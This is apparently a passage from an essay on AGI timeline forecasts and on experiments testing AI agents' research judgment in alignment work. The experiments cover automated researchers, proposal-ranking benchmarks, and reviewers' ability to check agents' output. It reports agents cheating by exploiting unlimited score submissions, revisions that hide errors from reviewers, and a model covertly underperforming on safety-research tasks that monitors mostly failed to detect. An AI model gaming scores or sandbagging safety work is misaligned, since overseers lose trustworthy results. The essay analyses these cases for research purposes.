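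Jurkovic's median date for AGI has moved a lot. In December 2024, it was the end of 2027. In February 2026, Jurkovic moved it to the end of 2029, because the predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish and AI had affected the world less than expected. In November, after METR's report, it moved back to about the end of 2027. A two-year course begun in February would have ended almost two years before AGI according to the forecast at the time, but after AGI according to the November forecast.

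Other experts changed their minds in the same way. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how its host recorded a video explaining why many experts' timelines had lengthened, but they were already shortening again by the time he published it. Because these forecasts are so unstable, they are a poor basis for a plan that depends on one of them being right.

Forecasters also disagree with each other. Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil about whether an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

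On Erdil's forecast, someone who starts two years of training in January 2027 has about an 80% chance of finishing before AI overtakes every expert, and could easily have a decade to use what they learned. On Kokotajlo's, their chance of finishing in time is below half. A three-month course looks reasonable on either forecast.

Which future to plan for depends on how much good a year of work could do in each, as well as on these odds. If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them could matter more. Someone who accepts this might plan for early AGI even while thinking it unlikely. But someone without relevant skills may have little to offer by then, and could do more good by preparing for AGI to arrive later.

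Short timelines count more heavily against training than against research, because an experienced researcher can keep producing useful results until agents take over, while a trainee may produce nothing until the training ends. Short timelines may also change which work should come first. If agents will soon run a certain kind of interpretability experiment far faster than people can, it may make sense to leave those experiments for later and work now on whatever people need to use the agents safely.

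Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. He thinks there is a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, but that some people have been too quick to treat it as the baseline.

Learning to direct current agents passes the first half of this test because it takes weeks and helps immediately, but the techniques may not last beyond the next few models. Learning to design evaluations does better on both halves if the learner builds evaluations that someone needs now. A five-year doctorate beginning in 2027 would end in 2032, eight years before Erdil's median for full automation. On Jurkovic's timeline, only the student's research from the first year or so would matter, which is a good reason to prefer a program that lets students start alignment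 research immediately.

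## What experiments show about AI and human research judgment

Forecasters disagree about when AI will take over research judgment, but several groups have tested how good AI's judgment already is. In 2026, AI agents beat experienced researchers at finding methods that raise a given score. It is less clear whether AI can choose what to work on, partly because researchers themselves often disagree about the right choice.

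### Agents and researchers on scored problems

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine automated alignment researchers to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. These researchers are AI agents that propose, test and improve alignment methods with little human help. The problem mirrors a future in which people supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

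Wen and colleagues measured success by how much of a performance gap each method recovered. The gap runs from the weak model's score (0%) to the score of a strong model trained on correct answers (100%). In a hypothetical example, if the weak model gets 60% of questions right and that strong model gets 80%, a method that gets 70% right recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap on a dataset of human preferences between chat replies. The agents recovered 97% within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a total cost of about $18,000.

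The agents had several advantages, though. They could invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit unlimited answers for scoring, which made cheating easier. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours.

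People had also done a lot of the work before the agents started. Wen and colleagues chose the problem and the measure, and tried to rid the data of accidental patterns that would give away the answers. The agents still found such patterns in the mathematics and coding data, so the researchers used those datasets only to check whether methods found on the chat data worked elsewhere. The best method worked on both, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it poorly.

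Agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so a person who approved only directions that seemed promising might have blocked some good ones. This supports the idea that search can replace taste when a score shows which attempts worked.

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents trained small models to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours.

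For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods. They averaged 2.5 years' experience, and all had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

This comparison was even less equal than the one in April, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas. The agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150, while the researchers offered about four ideas per fault. Even if people and agents had equally good ideas, the best of 150 would usually beat the best of four.

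The scoring further disadvantaged untested ideas. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each fault with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. A method that closes half the gap on three benchmarks and does nothing on a fourth therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 37.5%. An agent would see the zero and try to fix the method, but the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

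Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

In a fairer test of whether human ideas are useful, agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. All the agents had first read a survey of published methods, so they already had plenty of human ideas. But one more idea from an experienced researcher added little, and the researchers cost $150 an hour, compared with about $4 an hour to run an agent.

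People's choice of benchmarks mattered more. When agents worked to improve only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalize. Anthropic notes that even with the full set, its audits are only stand-ins for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive later training on other tasks.

### Designing experiments and choosing questions

Someone can be good at designing experiments without being good at choosing problems. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed problem and tested how well they designed experiments and drew conclusions from them. A separate coding agent ran all the experiments, so a model couldn't gain an advantage by being a better programmer.

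Sherburn defines research taste by how much computing a researcher's experiments need to reach a given score, so someone who matches an expert's score with half the computing has twice the expert's taste. On eight AI development tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end puts the model ahead.

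By this measure, the best models' taste had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent change in pace. The two rates can differ this much because, when extra experiments raise a score only slowly, it takes a lot more computing to get even a slightly better score.

AI seems to do worse when it has to choose the research question itself. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political science differs a lot from alignment, but this gap is what one would expect from Africa's ranking of research tasks.

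### Can AI recognize a good alignment proposal?

The most direct test in alignment is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which measures whether models prefer the same research proposals as experienced safety researchers.

The team started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have led to them, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

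Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, drawn from just 50 proposals.

The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% interval is

60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 60% ± 10 points

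so Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 70%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats the pairs as independent and many of them share a proposal.

Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. The actual scores ran from about 41% to 60%, so the overall results look a lot like guessing.

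There is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more, and it got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question better, despite instructions not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, so developers may be able to fix this weakness fairly easily.

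Being a strong agent doesn't seem to help a model much to agree with researchers about proposals. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for agents.

Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. They based this on scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person whose label was being checked. But these researchers had discussed the proposals with someone else, while the models worked alone.

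Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even after discussion, agreement was clearly above chance only when they were highly confident. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, so they might agree more if they had longer. Still, the result complicates the advice to build research judgment, because an employer who asks two experienced people to pick the better proposal may often find that they disagree.

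TASTE also can't show that AI judges proposals better than people do, because it counts every disagreement with the label as a mistake. Suppose two researchers each pick the better proposal 87% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree on about 77% of pairs:

0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77

A perfect judge would score 87% on one researcher's labels. A model that copied that researcher's mistakes could score higher despite having worse judgment. And if researchers tend to make the same mistakes, a perfect judge could score lower than an ordinary researcher. A score above 77% could therefore mean either that a model had excellent judgment or that it was good at imitating these ten people.

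Comparing AI proposals with later research has a similar problem, because a brilliant idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Testing whether AI has better judgment than people would require carrying out both sets of proposals and comparing the results, which is becoming practical now that agents can run many of the experiments.

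### Many agents choosing at once

Researchers in a field also need to choose different projects from one another. Agents are bad at this by default, because copies of one model tend to choose the same project. When Wen and colleagues let their nine agents choose freely, the agents soon settled on a few approaches. Giving each agent a different direction produced faster progress and a better final result.

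Chen and colleagues found no such benefit from different human ideas, and the range of ideas their agents tried didn't predict how well the agents did. One possible reason is that these agents ran on a newer model and had read a literature survey, so they may have needed less help finding good approaches.

Agents crowd onto the same projects even more when they can choose any project. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes an experiment by Averroes Labs in which 120 agents each picked an AI safety project. Their choices overlapped as much as if they had been spread evenly over about 60 projects. After the lab gave the agents a short set of instructions, the equivalent figure rose to about 890.

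The instructions tell an agent to divide the field into five to ten options, weight each by how promising its projects look, and draw one with a random number generator. The agent then repeats the process within that option until it reaches a single project. The random draw is essential, because when agents listed their options and then took their favorite, their choices weren't clearly more spread out than those of agents with no help.

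Fantl reports that people choose far more varied research directions than agents do, so a person with an unusual direction can add something that another copy of an agent can't. But if a paragraph of instructions also makes agents choose more varied directions, having an unusual one won't protect a researcher's job for long, and it also has to be good. The lab couldn't measure how much agents lose by working on projects they consider less promising, so it isn't clear how much the extra variety is worth.

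### Can people check the work?

Chen and colleagues chose faults with existing benchmarks partly because Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving warned in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) that reviewers can miss an automated researcher's errors on hard-to-supervise tasks. People make mistakes in research too, but there are several reasons to expect an agent's to be harder to find.

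Review can select for hidden errors. Suppose agents write 100 reports, 20 contain a serious error, and a reviewer catches half of those. If the team discards those 10 reports, 10 of the remaining 90 are wrong. If the agents instead revise the 10 until the reviewer accepts them, and half the revisions only hide the error, 15 of the 100 approved reports are wrong. Training a model on the reviewer's approval could have the same effect on a much larger scale.

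Agents also produce too much for people to check closely. Chen and colleagues had each agent describe its method before seeing any results and used an AI monitor to compare the description with the code. This check makes it harder for an agent to invent an explanation afterwards. But the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the same things they did. For the same reason, agreement between two copies of an agent is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who work independently.

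Some of the methods are also unfamiliar. Wen and colleagues called certain ideas "alien", including one that chose training examples by combining four measures of how well each label fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data. Knowing where ordinary methods usually go wrong is less help to a reviewer judging a method like this.

An agent may also do less than it could. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when coding tasks looked like safety research and about 16% when matched tasks looked like capabilities research. OpenAI also reported that its monitors mostly failed to detect this underperformance. A manager who sees only a disappointing result could wrongly blame the idea and drop it.

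Optimists often reply that grading research is easier than producing it, which tends to be true when the reviewer has a proof or a test result to rely on. Checking a proof usually takes much less skill than finding one, and someone who could not have invented the agents' best training method can still see that it recovered 97% of the gap. But someone reading a proposal has to predict what would happen if a team carried it out, and the researchers in the April experiment were often wrong about that.

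The reasons why researchers disagreed in TASTE give some idea of how far better checking could go. Baig and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% |
| Different views of a proposal's importance, novelty or chance of success, or of how to weigh them | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
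| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far proposals had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Clearer writing, closer reading and a literature search could settle many of the cases in the four rows above "Other", which make up 37% of the total. AI can already help with all three. Experiments could settle many disagreements about facts, and agents are making experiments easier to run. But experiments and careful reading would settle fewer of the disagreements about what makes a proposal worth pursuing, because researchers can agree on what a project would find and still disagree about whether it matters.
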